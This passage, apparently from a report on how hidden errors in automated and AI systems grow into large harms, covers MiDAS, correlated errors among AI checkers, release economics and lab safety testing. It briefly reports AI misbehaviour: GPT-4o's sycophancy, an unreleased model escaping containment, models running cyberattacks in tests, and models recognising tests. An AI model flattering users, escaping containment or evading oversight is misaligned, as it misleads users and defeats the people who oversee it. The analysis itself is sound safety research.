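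An audit of denials would still miss wrong approvals, which need a sample of their own. It also cannot show whether a refused treatment would have worked, because it only checks whether the decision followed the rules, given what was in the file. Finding that out requires letting a few of the refused cases go ahead. The lender could do this by accepting 30 of its 300 refused applicants at random. If 20 repaid and ten defaulted, it could estimate that between about 50 and 80 per cent of all 300 would have repaid. A hospital could not decide at random which coma patients to keep on life support just to test a prediction, so in medicine the fairest equivalent is often to randomise who has access to the model.

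Like tests before release, audits of a few hundred cases often miss rare faults. If an error occurs once in 10,000 decisions, a doctor's report of a denial that refers to the wrong part of the spine may be more likely to reveal it than the whole audit.

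## How a hidden error grows into a catastrophe

Most hidden errors do little harm because the system rarely makes them, few people rely on it, or somebody soon corrects them. An error can become severe if it repeats many times before anyone discovers it, if the same fault affects many systems or safeguards at once, if it triggers other failures, or if a single case does enormous harm.

### Accumulation

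The number of uses, and with it the total harm, keeps growing for as long as a fault goes undetected. The expected harm before discovery is roughly

failure rate × uses per day × days undetected × harm per failure

Suppose a bank's fraud filter handles 2 million payments a day and wrongly blocks one in 10,000, costing the customer $50 each time. It makes 200 wrong blocks a day, which cost customers $10,000. If the bank discovers the fault after three days, the total is $30,000. If it takes a year, the total is $3.65 million, even though the error rate is the same.

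The harm from each failure can also grow until somebody corrects it. If a fault causes *r* failures a day, and each does a further *g* of harm every day until discovery on day *T*, the total is roughly

*r* × *g* × *T*²/2

When new errors occur every day and each keeps causing harm until it is fixed, doubling the delay roughly quadruples the total harm. If a system wrongly blocks 200 customers a day and each loses $5 for every day they stay blocked, the losses reach about $450,000 after 30 days and $1.8 million after 60.

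### Michigan's MiDAS system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), partly to detect benefit fraud. MiDAS applied fixed rules rather than learned ones. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan described its "logic trees" and called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". When an employer's records conflicted with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Failing to answer within 10 days online or 14 by post led to a finding of intentional fraud. So did certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant also said that the mistake was unintentional.

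If nobody appealed within 30 days, MiDAS issued a bill for the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. It could then intercept tax refunds, and the agency could take money from wages. The lead plaintiff's bill was $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

Government Technology, a trade publication, reports that MiDAS ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, or 675 days. Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and reversed 85 per cent of them, according to the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). That is about 34,000 wrong findings, or about 50 a day. If the fault had been discovered after 30 days, there would have been about 1,500 wrong findings at the same rate.

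The higher error rate of 93 per cent that is often quoted comes from an earlier review of only some of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Both percentages are shares of fraud findings, so they do not mean that MiDAS got most claims wrong. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Many of the accused may therefore have owed a repayment but not the penalty.

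The harm often came long after the error. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), an appeals court found that none of the four remaining plaintiffs had lost current benefits. The state denied them new benefits or took their tax refunds or wages months or years later. The court ruled in favour of two agency supervisors, partly because these plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before these losses. But some of the accused had moved or no longer checked an account they had used only while unemployed.

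When people challenged the fraud findings, their lawyers discovered that the state had no evidence for them, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after public criticism. By then some people had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. A $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of those affected received final approval only in January 2024 (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).

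Human involvement was only a partial safeguard. The agency also reviewed 22,589 cases that MiDAS had started and then passed to an investigator, and reversed 44 per cent of them. Staff could decide such cases, but they used the same logic trees as MiDAS. The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 per cent of reversals in an interim count to averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. Somebody who earned $1,000 a week for six weeks and then lost their job would appear to have earned $462 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including those in which they truthfully reported no work. An investigator who checked the case against the averaged figure would repeat the mistake.

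### Common-cause failure

In a common-cause failure, several safeguards or systems fail together because they share a fault, such as the averaged wages in Michigan. As with Reason's layers of defence, three independent checks that each miss 1 per cent of errors let only one in a million through. But if a tenth of each check's misses have a common cause that defeats all three at once, the share that gets through is

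0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001

or one in a thousand. The common cause accounts for almost all of it, so a fourth check with the same weakness would make hardly any difference.

This matters for AI because developers increasingly use one language model to check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two checkers accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance is

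*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

If two checks each wrongly accept 1 per cent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will accept about 0.31 per cent of false claims, about 31 times as many as if their errors were independent.

### Correlated errors in language models

Different language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

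Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and some answer keys are wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. All 37 chose the same answer on one question, and 36 agreed on each of six others. The paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test.

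Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a sturdier answer key, the majority view of 100 people on each item. Nine models from seven families judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent judges would have been expected to produce fewer than one such case. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9 per cent of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure, so the difficulty of the items is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

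Correlations between pairs also don't measure how often all the checkers fail together. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of error, and two teams of checkers, each made up of X, Y and Z, miss them as follows.

| Kind of error | Who misses it in team A | Who misses it in team B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y and Z | X and Y |
| 2 | X | X and Z |
| 3 | Y | Y and Z |
| 4 | Z | Nobody |

In both teams, each checker misses half of the errors, and a quarter of the errors get past both checkers in any pair. But team A as a whole misses a quarter of the errors, while team B catches them all.

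*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) counted how often 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models of mid-2026, all failed on the same mathematics problem. This happened on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 per cent, whereas the correlations between pairs of models predicted about eight, or 2.3 per cent. Seventeen cases is a small number, and a few errors in the answer key would explain much of the excess. Still, a developer who plans to rely on several models should count how often they all fail on the same problem, which takes no more data than measuring the correlations.

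Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, reading their verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one reading method, errors had a correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another method it was slightly higher for mixed pairs. These checkers made many errors, so much of the overlap would have occurred by chance. The formula implies that variety helps more when the individual checkers are accurate. If both error rates were 1 per cent, the same fall in correlation would remove about 27 per cent of the shared errors.

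Gorbett and colleagues also describe a method for finding some shared errors without an answer key. For example, a tester asks both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Depending on the data, the method exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It cannot expose cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

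### Many institutions, one model

A fault does more damage when many institutions depend on the same model. Suppose 20 hospitals each use a model with a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious fault. The expected number of affected hospitals is one, whether they use 20 unrelated models or all use the same one. But the chance that all 20 are affected is practically zero with unrelated models and 5 per cent with a shared one. If all 20 are affected, patients cannot avoid the fault by going to another of these hospitals.

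Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring, using real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms used language models chosen at random from a varied set, about 20 per cent got none. If every firm used one model that always produced the same ranking, 75 per cent would get none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so rejection by all 20 firms is not necessarily an error.

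Sharing a model may also have benefits. In theoretical work cited by Kim and colleagues, Peng and Garg argue that applicants can benefit on average because those with several offers can choose the job they prefer. A shared model can also receive more testing than 20 separate ones, and one repair can reach every user, as Waymo's school-bus update did. But sharing replaces many small failures with a few very large ones, which is a bad trade if the large ones would overwhelm the people who have to fix them.

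### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Several small faults can also combine in ways nobody expected. The best-known account of such accidents is the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), whose central case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Other readings suggested that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply.

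Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect each other through connections that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly leads to the next, with little slack and little time to intervene. When a system has both properties, a failure spreads before operators can understand it. Extra safety devices may make things worse by adding more connections. Managers also face a dilemma, because complexity requires staff to improvise, while tight coupling requires them to follow central instructions exactly.

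Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, reached a more hopeful view by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with remarkably few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They called these high-reliability organisations. Carriers have a strict hierarchy, but in busy flight operations decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and even junior sailors can halt a landing. Crews train constantly, several people watch each critical step, and commanders encourage sailors to report their own mistakes.

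The carriers are good evidence against Perrow's dilemma, because their crews both improvise and follow strict procedures. They are weaker evidence against his claim that accidents are inevitable, since a good record cannot rule out a rare disaster. Perrow's theory is also weak because he gave no clear way to measure complexity or coupling before an accident. Andrew Hopkins disputes even the theory's central case in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001). A similar valve had stuck open at another American plant in 1977, and the industry had failed to pass on the lesson.

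Many AI services would be difficult to run like an aircraft carrier. A deck crew sees within seconds whether a landing has gone well, but a lender may wait a year to learn whether a decision was right. When feedback is that slow, it is probably more practical to loosen the coupling between a system's decisions and their consequences. Michigan, for example, could have required someone to confirm each finding against the original evidence before MiDAS began to collect money.

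### The outages of November 2026

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that companies and the government said there was no evidence that a series of technology failures in November 2026 were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. To many people, the failures looked like one connected catastrophe. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had problems on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had problems the next day.

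The explanations given so far support this. JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug, while the FAA said a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that an outage-tracking service received nearly 6 million US problem reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But the service counted only three major outages in the past 30 days, compared with a typical five. If major outages occur at random at the typical rate, about one week in nine will have at least three.

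Microsoft's outage fits Perrow's account. The company traced it partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun to install over the summer. The defect became serious when traffic rose and fewer servers were available, and the servers were then overwhelmed as they tried to recover.

In a small example of such a cascade, ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second, and users send 850 a second in total. If one server fails, the others can cope. If two fail, 50 requests a second go unanswered, and users send them again on top of the usual 850. After ten minutes, 30,000 requests are waiting. Repairing one server then leaves room for only 50 extra requests a second, so clearing the backlog takes another ten minutes. If overloaded servers also crash, the service may not recover until engineers turn users away. More spare capacity or a limit on repeated requests would prevent this,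 even if nobody found the original defect.

Microsoft said that AI and agents did not cause its outage, but AI may have contributed indirectly to the NSA's. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed that outage on urgent fixes to PHP, a programming language in which AI had helped to find security flaws. The NSA mentioned only scheduled maintenance. A rush to install fixes could cause failures at many organisations in the same month even if their systems had no flaw in common, but so far there is evidence of this for only one of the outages.

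### Heavy-tailed losses

A small average loss so far can be falsely reassuring if rare events cause most of the harm. Suppose that most incidents cost $10,000 but one in 1,000 costs $100 million. The true average is about $110,000. After 200 incidents, there is an 82 per cent chance that no large one has occurred and the average so far is still $10,000, about one eleventh of the true figure.

The same problem arises when losses come in every size. In a heavy-tailed distribution, large losses become rarer only slowly as their size increases. A common model gives the chance that a loss exceeds *x* as

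(*m*/*x*)^α

where *m* is the smallest loss and a lower α means a heavier tail. If α is greater than 1, the true average is α*m*/(α − 1). With a smallest loss of $10,000 and an α of 1.1, the average is again $110,000.

On average, one loss in *n* exceeds *m* × *n*^(1/α), which is a reasonable guide to the largest loss in *n* incidents. For 200 incidents, it is about $1.2 million. Losses above any size *x* account for (*m*/*x*)^(α − 1) of the true average, which is 62 per cent when *x* is $1.2 million. More than half of the average therefore comes from losses larger than any in a typical record of 200 incidents. Even after 10,000 incidents, the missing share would be 43 per cent.

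This argument depends heavily on α. If α were 3, losses above the largest expected in 200 incidents would contribute only 3 per cent of the average, and the record would be a good guide. AI incidents are too few and too patchily reported to show which value is closer. However, accumulation and shared faults both make a heavy tail more likely, because they allow one defect to harm either a few people or a great many.

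Developers can reduce the risk without knowing α by limiting the largest possible loss. In the example with an α of 1.1, a safeguard that capped every loss at $1 million would affect only about one incident in 160 but would reduce the average loss from $110,000 to $47,000. For a system like MiDAS, the safeguard might limit how many people the system can penalise before somebody audits a sample of its decisions.

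### AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

Several recent AI incidents fit part of this account. Waymo's cars shared the same school-bus fault, but the situations that triggered it were rare. Copilot's errors with confidential emails had time to accumulate, though Microsoft has not disclosed how many there were. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal went undetected for weeks, but it was a single intrusion with apparently minor effects.

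The American Medicare pilot resembles MiDAS most closely, in its scale and its undelivered decision letters. But the pilot requires a human to review every denial, and doctors' complaints exposed problems within months. It is too early to know how many denials were wrong or how much harm they did.

None of these incidents became a catastrophe for a whole population. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) rightly insist on separate evidence for each of four steps: an initial failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any chance to recover. The incidents provide plenty of evidence for the first step and some for the second, but little for the last two. A two-year record is also too short to rule out a catastrophe that happens once every ten years.

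## Why systems are released before their failure modes are known

A developer could find more faults by testing for longer, but testing costs money and delays any benefits from the system. Every developer therefore stops testing eventually, usually before finding every failure mode. How soon it stops depends a good deal on who will pay for the harm caused by the faults it missed.

### When a developer stops testing

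Let *c* be what one more day of testing costs the developer, mostly in lost sales, and let *H*(*T*) be the expected harm after release if testing lasts *T* days. The developer pays for only a share *s* of that harm, through compensation, repairs and lost customers. Other people bear the rest. The developer's own total cost is

*cT* + *sH*(*T*)

It does best to test until one more day costs as much as the harm it would save itself from paying for. If each day removes a fraction *k* of the remaining harm, so that *H*(*T*) = *H*₀ × exp(−*kT*), that point comes after

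*T* = ln(*skH*₀/*c*)/*k*

days, and the expected harm is then *c*/(*sk*). Halving the developer's share doubles the harm that remains.

For example, a system released without testing might do $100 million of harm, and each day of testing might remove 2 per cent of the remaining harm.

| Developer's share of the harm | Cost of a day's delay | Days of testing | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $100,000 | 150 | $5 million |
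| One tenth | $100,000 | 35 | $50 million |
| All | $500,000 | 69 | $25 million |
| One tenth | $500,000 | 0 | $100 million |

At the lower cost of delay, a developer that pays for a tenth of the harm saves about $7 million by releasing after 35 days instead of 150, but the harm to everyone else rises by about $40 million.

Real testing seldom removes the same share of harm every day, because it finds frequent faults before rare ones. The developer also has to guess *H*₀, so an early release doesn't prove bad faith. The formula contains only the product of *s* and *H*₀, so a developer that would pay for all the harm but underestimates it tenfold stops testing on the same day as one that knows the true figure and would pay for a tenth of it.

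### Rivals

Delay can cost more when a rival takes customers in the meantime, as in the lower half of the table. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, covers a more extreme case, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI and only the winner counts.

Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level *v* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

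Suppose there are two teams that know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The other team can overtake only by setting its safety just below *v* − Δ, which makes overtaking worth about *v* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*v*. It will hold back as long as the second amount is at least as large, which means that the leader can afford a safety level of at most

*v* = Δ/*e*

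If the leading team is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is complete (*e* = 1), it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If *e* is 0.5, the chance falls to 40 per cent, and if *e* is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that adding teams can increase the danger, and that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities.

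Most product releases differ from the model because a company that launches second can still sell its product, and one whose product fails in public may lose customers to a more careful rival. The model supports the claim that a narrow lead discourages caution better than it supports any estimate of how much testing a real company skips.

### Anomalies that come to seem normal

An organisation can also come to underestimate the harm without anyone deciding to take a risk. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this happened before the US space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber seals in one of the booster rockets.

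Engineers had first seen damage to such a seal in 1981, after the second shuttle flight. The design allowed for no damage, but the shuttle had returned safely, so they analysed the damage and concluded that the seals had a safety margin. Damage on later flights then looked like something they had already examined and accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, managers mostly followed the rules, but pressure on time and money had shaped what people in the organisation regarded as an acceptable risk. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

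The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying because the forecast temperature was far below that of any earlier launch. They could not prove that the seals would fail, and their managers overruled them. The shuttle had by then flown 24 times without a disaster. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only a loss rate above about 12 per cent, and it was even weaker evidence about a launch in the cold.

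Safe flights are some evidence of safety, so NASA could reasonably lower its estimate of the danger a little after each one. But it mistakenly counted flights with damaged seals as plain successes, even though the damage also showed that the seals did not work as their designers had intended. Similarly, the Therac-25 operators had learned to press a key and carry on after a malfunction message.

### The GPT-4o release

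In April 2025 OpenAI overrode a weaker warning of the same kind when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The results of its standard tests looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to compare their reactions with reactions to the old one, and these users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour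 felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it.

The company launched anyway because the results were good, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so testing with more users would only have made the update look safer. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were the only evidence relevant to the fault.

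OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. It has since said that it will let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good. The episode shows how a company can weigh evidence badly. It does not prove that commercial pressure caused the mistake, since OpenAI's account does not mention a deadline or a competitor.

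### Testing time at the AI companies

The *Financial Times* reported evidence of such pressure in the same month. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to assess OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for the later o3, and that sources attributed the change to competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

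The sources were anonymous, and the number of days spent on testing is a crude measure of how much was done, since automated tests can now do in an afternoon what once took weeks. But automation does not help much with faults that nobody has thought to test for, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

By 2026 some companies had accepted delays, although none publishes comparable figures for how long it tests each model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused some work on Astra, a forthcoming model, and delayed its wider release after finding that it was much better than expected at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in the company's own safety framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath,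 2026) adds that another unreleased model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI moved resources from training to safety. Anthropic also reported slowing part of its training (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). OpenAI had released Astra by November, so the delay lasted about three months at most.

These decisions suggest that competition does not always override caution. But both companies acted after their models had caused incidents, and they chose for themselves when to slow down and when to resume. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by the campaigner Nathan Calvin that Anthropic has dropped its earlier promise to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defends the change as necessary flexibility and points to decisions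 that cost Anthropic money, including a delay to its Mythos model. In the race model, a company that stops falls behind rivals that have not promised to do the same, which may explain why a company would want such flexibility.

Outside testers may see a model only briefly. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. It chose a minimal set of tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did too well for that, and METR said it would need to develop harder tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on background trends and information from Anthropic.

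### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic reports on the risks of its models every few months, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) describes possible latent failures. The company argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against its developers' intentions, that is present across all situations without its knowledge. It argues separately that the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low. It acknowledges that such faults may be harder to find than it expects, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

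SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" after three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing material omitted from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

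A safety argument based on a model's limited capability gets weaker as models improve, even if nothing else changes. A developer that mistakes a "low risk" finding for evidence that its safeguards work may apply that finding to the next release, where it no longer holds. This would be similar to the mistake made with the shuttle's seals.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had much more access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed one of Anthropic's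 early-warning thresholds.

Both reviews came out more than three months after that date, too late to delay the use of those models. Exposure also begins before public release. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's staff were already heavily using an unreleased model called Model 2, and the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was also running internally.

### What evidence lies behind medical clearance

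Medical devices can be compared more broadly because US regulators publish a summary for each product. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not have to test the new device on patients in a prospective trial.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the summaries of all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56 per cent), stated that there was none for 218, and did not indicate whether there was one for the other 180. Only 12 of the studies were randomised trials. Fewer than a third of the studies gave results by sex and fewer than a quarter by age, so for most devices a reader could not check whether the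 average hid poor performance in a particular sex or age group.

Studies that test whether patients do better are rarer still. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked 34 devices to registered trials, of which three measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The study searched for trials mainly through links on the FDA's pages, so it may have missed some. Some devices also may not need a trial that measures survival, such as a tool that only speeds up a radiologist's paperwork.

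### Two studies of recalls

If weak evidence lets faults through, devices with less evidence should be recalled more often. A recall here can mean a repair or a corrected label as well as withdrawal from sale. Two studies of largely the same devices reached different conclusions about how strongly weak evidence is linked to recalls.

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
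| Devices recalled | 60 | 43 |
| Timing | 43% of 182 recall events within a year | Median of 458 days from approval |
| Link with missing evidence | Odds ratio 2.8 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) | Hazard ratio 1.39 (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52) |

The figure of 43 per cent comes from *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025). It is a share of recall events, and one device can account for several. It also tends to exaggerate how early recalls come, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late one. The paper's survival analysis, which allows for this, shows that about 3.4 per cent of devices had a recall in the first year, then roughly 1.6 per cent a year over the next two years and 0.9 per cent a year over the two after that. Recalls do cluster early, but more than 96 per cent of devices had none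 in their first year.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that makers recalled 2.6 per cent of devices with a clinical study, 7.8 per cent of those without one and 7.2 per cent of those whose summary did not include this information. Statistical adjustment removed much of the gap. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 3.7 per cent with a study, 4.9 per cent without one and 5.4 per cent if the information was missing. The interval around the hazard ratio of 1.39 includes 1, a value that would mean no link.

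The weaker result, from Ren and colleagues, may understate the link between missing studies and recalls. Their method deliberately pulls uncertain effects towards zero, which is sensible with 43 recalls and more than 30 possible explanations. They also adjusted for problems reported after release. If a missing study leads to problems in use that then lead to a recall, this adjustment removes part of the effect they were looking for. But the stronger result, from Lee and colleagues, may partly reflect a few devices with many recalls each. A modest link seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

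Lee and colleagues also found that companies listed on the stock market made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push such companies to launch faster, but say this needs further study. The difference could also arise because listed companies sell more units to more hospitals, which gives users more chances to find a fault, or because they have larger departments for dealing with complaints. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors in young companies reward clearance more than proof of benefit, but they did not measure how this affects testing.

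The official causes of recalls don't show why companies released devices before finding their faults. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, found that software design accounted for 42 per cent of 162 recalls of AI devices, while makers were still investigating another 23 per cent. A design fault may come from haste, inexperience or bad luck. To tell these apart, researchers would need internal records of when a company planned to launch and which tests it left out.

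### The case for releasing early

Some faults appear only in real use. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o, and ordinary use exposed it within days. Another month of the same tests would probably not have revealed the problem.

Delay can also do harm. By Waymo's figures, its cars were involved in about three fewer crashes with injuries per million miles than human drivers would have been. At that rate, if people had driven 10 million of those miles instead, there would have been about 30 more such crashes. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, found that in most of its scenarios, allowing self-driving cars on the road when they were 10 per cent safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

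The release model can include this. If each day's delay also costs the public a benefit *b*, the best stopping point for society as a whole is

*T* = ln[*kH*₀/(*c* + *b*)]/*k*

In the earlier example, a benefit of $900,000 a day gives a release at 35 days, the same time chosen by the developer that paid for a tenth of the harm. So the fact that a developer escaped most of the cost does not by itself show that it released too early. But this calculation treats a benefit to one person as making up for an injury to another, and people who never agreed to take part may reasonably object.

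Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, because both the organisations and their regulators demand reliability. This fits much of medicine and aviation, where slow adoption gives people time to find faults while few depend on the system. It fits less well when AI arrives as a feature of software an organisation already uses. Epic's first sepsis model spread this way before outsiders had tested it properly.

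### Staged release and the Utah pilot

A staged release is a compromise in which the developer widens a system's use step by step and checks the results before each step, so that real use can expose faults while few people are at risk.

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the stages of the pilot. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Then, up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterward. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

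By the rule of three, 100 cases without an error would show only that the error rate is probably below 3 per cent, and 500 would lower the limit to 0.6 per cent. In general, if *n* cases have passed without an error, the next *m* cases could still contain as many as

3*m*/*n*

errors on average. The step from 100 patients to 500 therefore allows for up to 12 errors among the next 400. If the service then grew to 100,000 patients, the limit of 0.6 per cent would allow 600.

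Even these limits hold only if the physicians notice every error. If they caught only 70 per cent, 500 cases with no detected errors would put the limit at about 0.9 per cent. Automation bias makes physicians more likely to miss errors, and a bad reaction may appear only weeks later, after the pilot has moved to its next stage.

The weekly sample is the weakest check for rare faults. If the service issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, one in 1,000 is wrong, and physicians check 20 a week, the sample will include a wrong prescription about once every 50 weeks. By then, about 50 patients will have received one.

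This may be good enough for acne. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, so most errors should be mild and reversible. This restriction probably does more for safety than the case counts do. But 100 and 500 cases would be far too few for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose, so a state that extends the scheme to other drugs should not simply copy the numbers.

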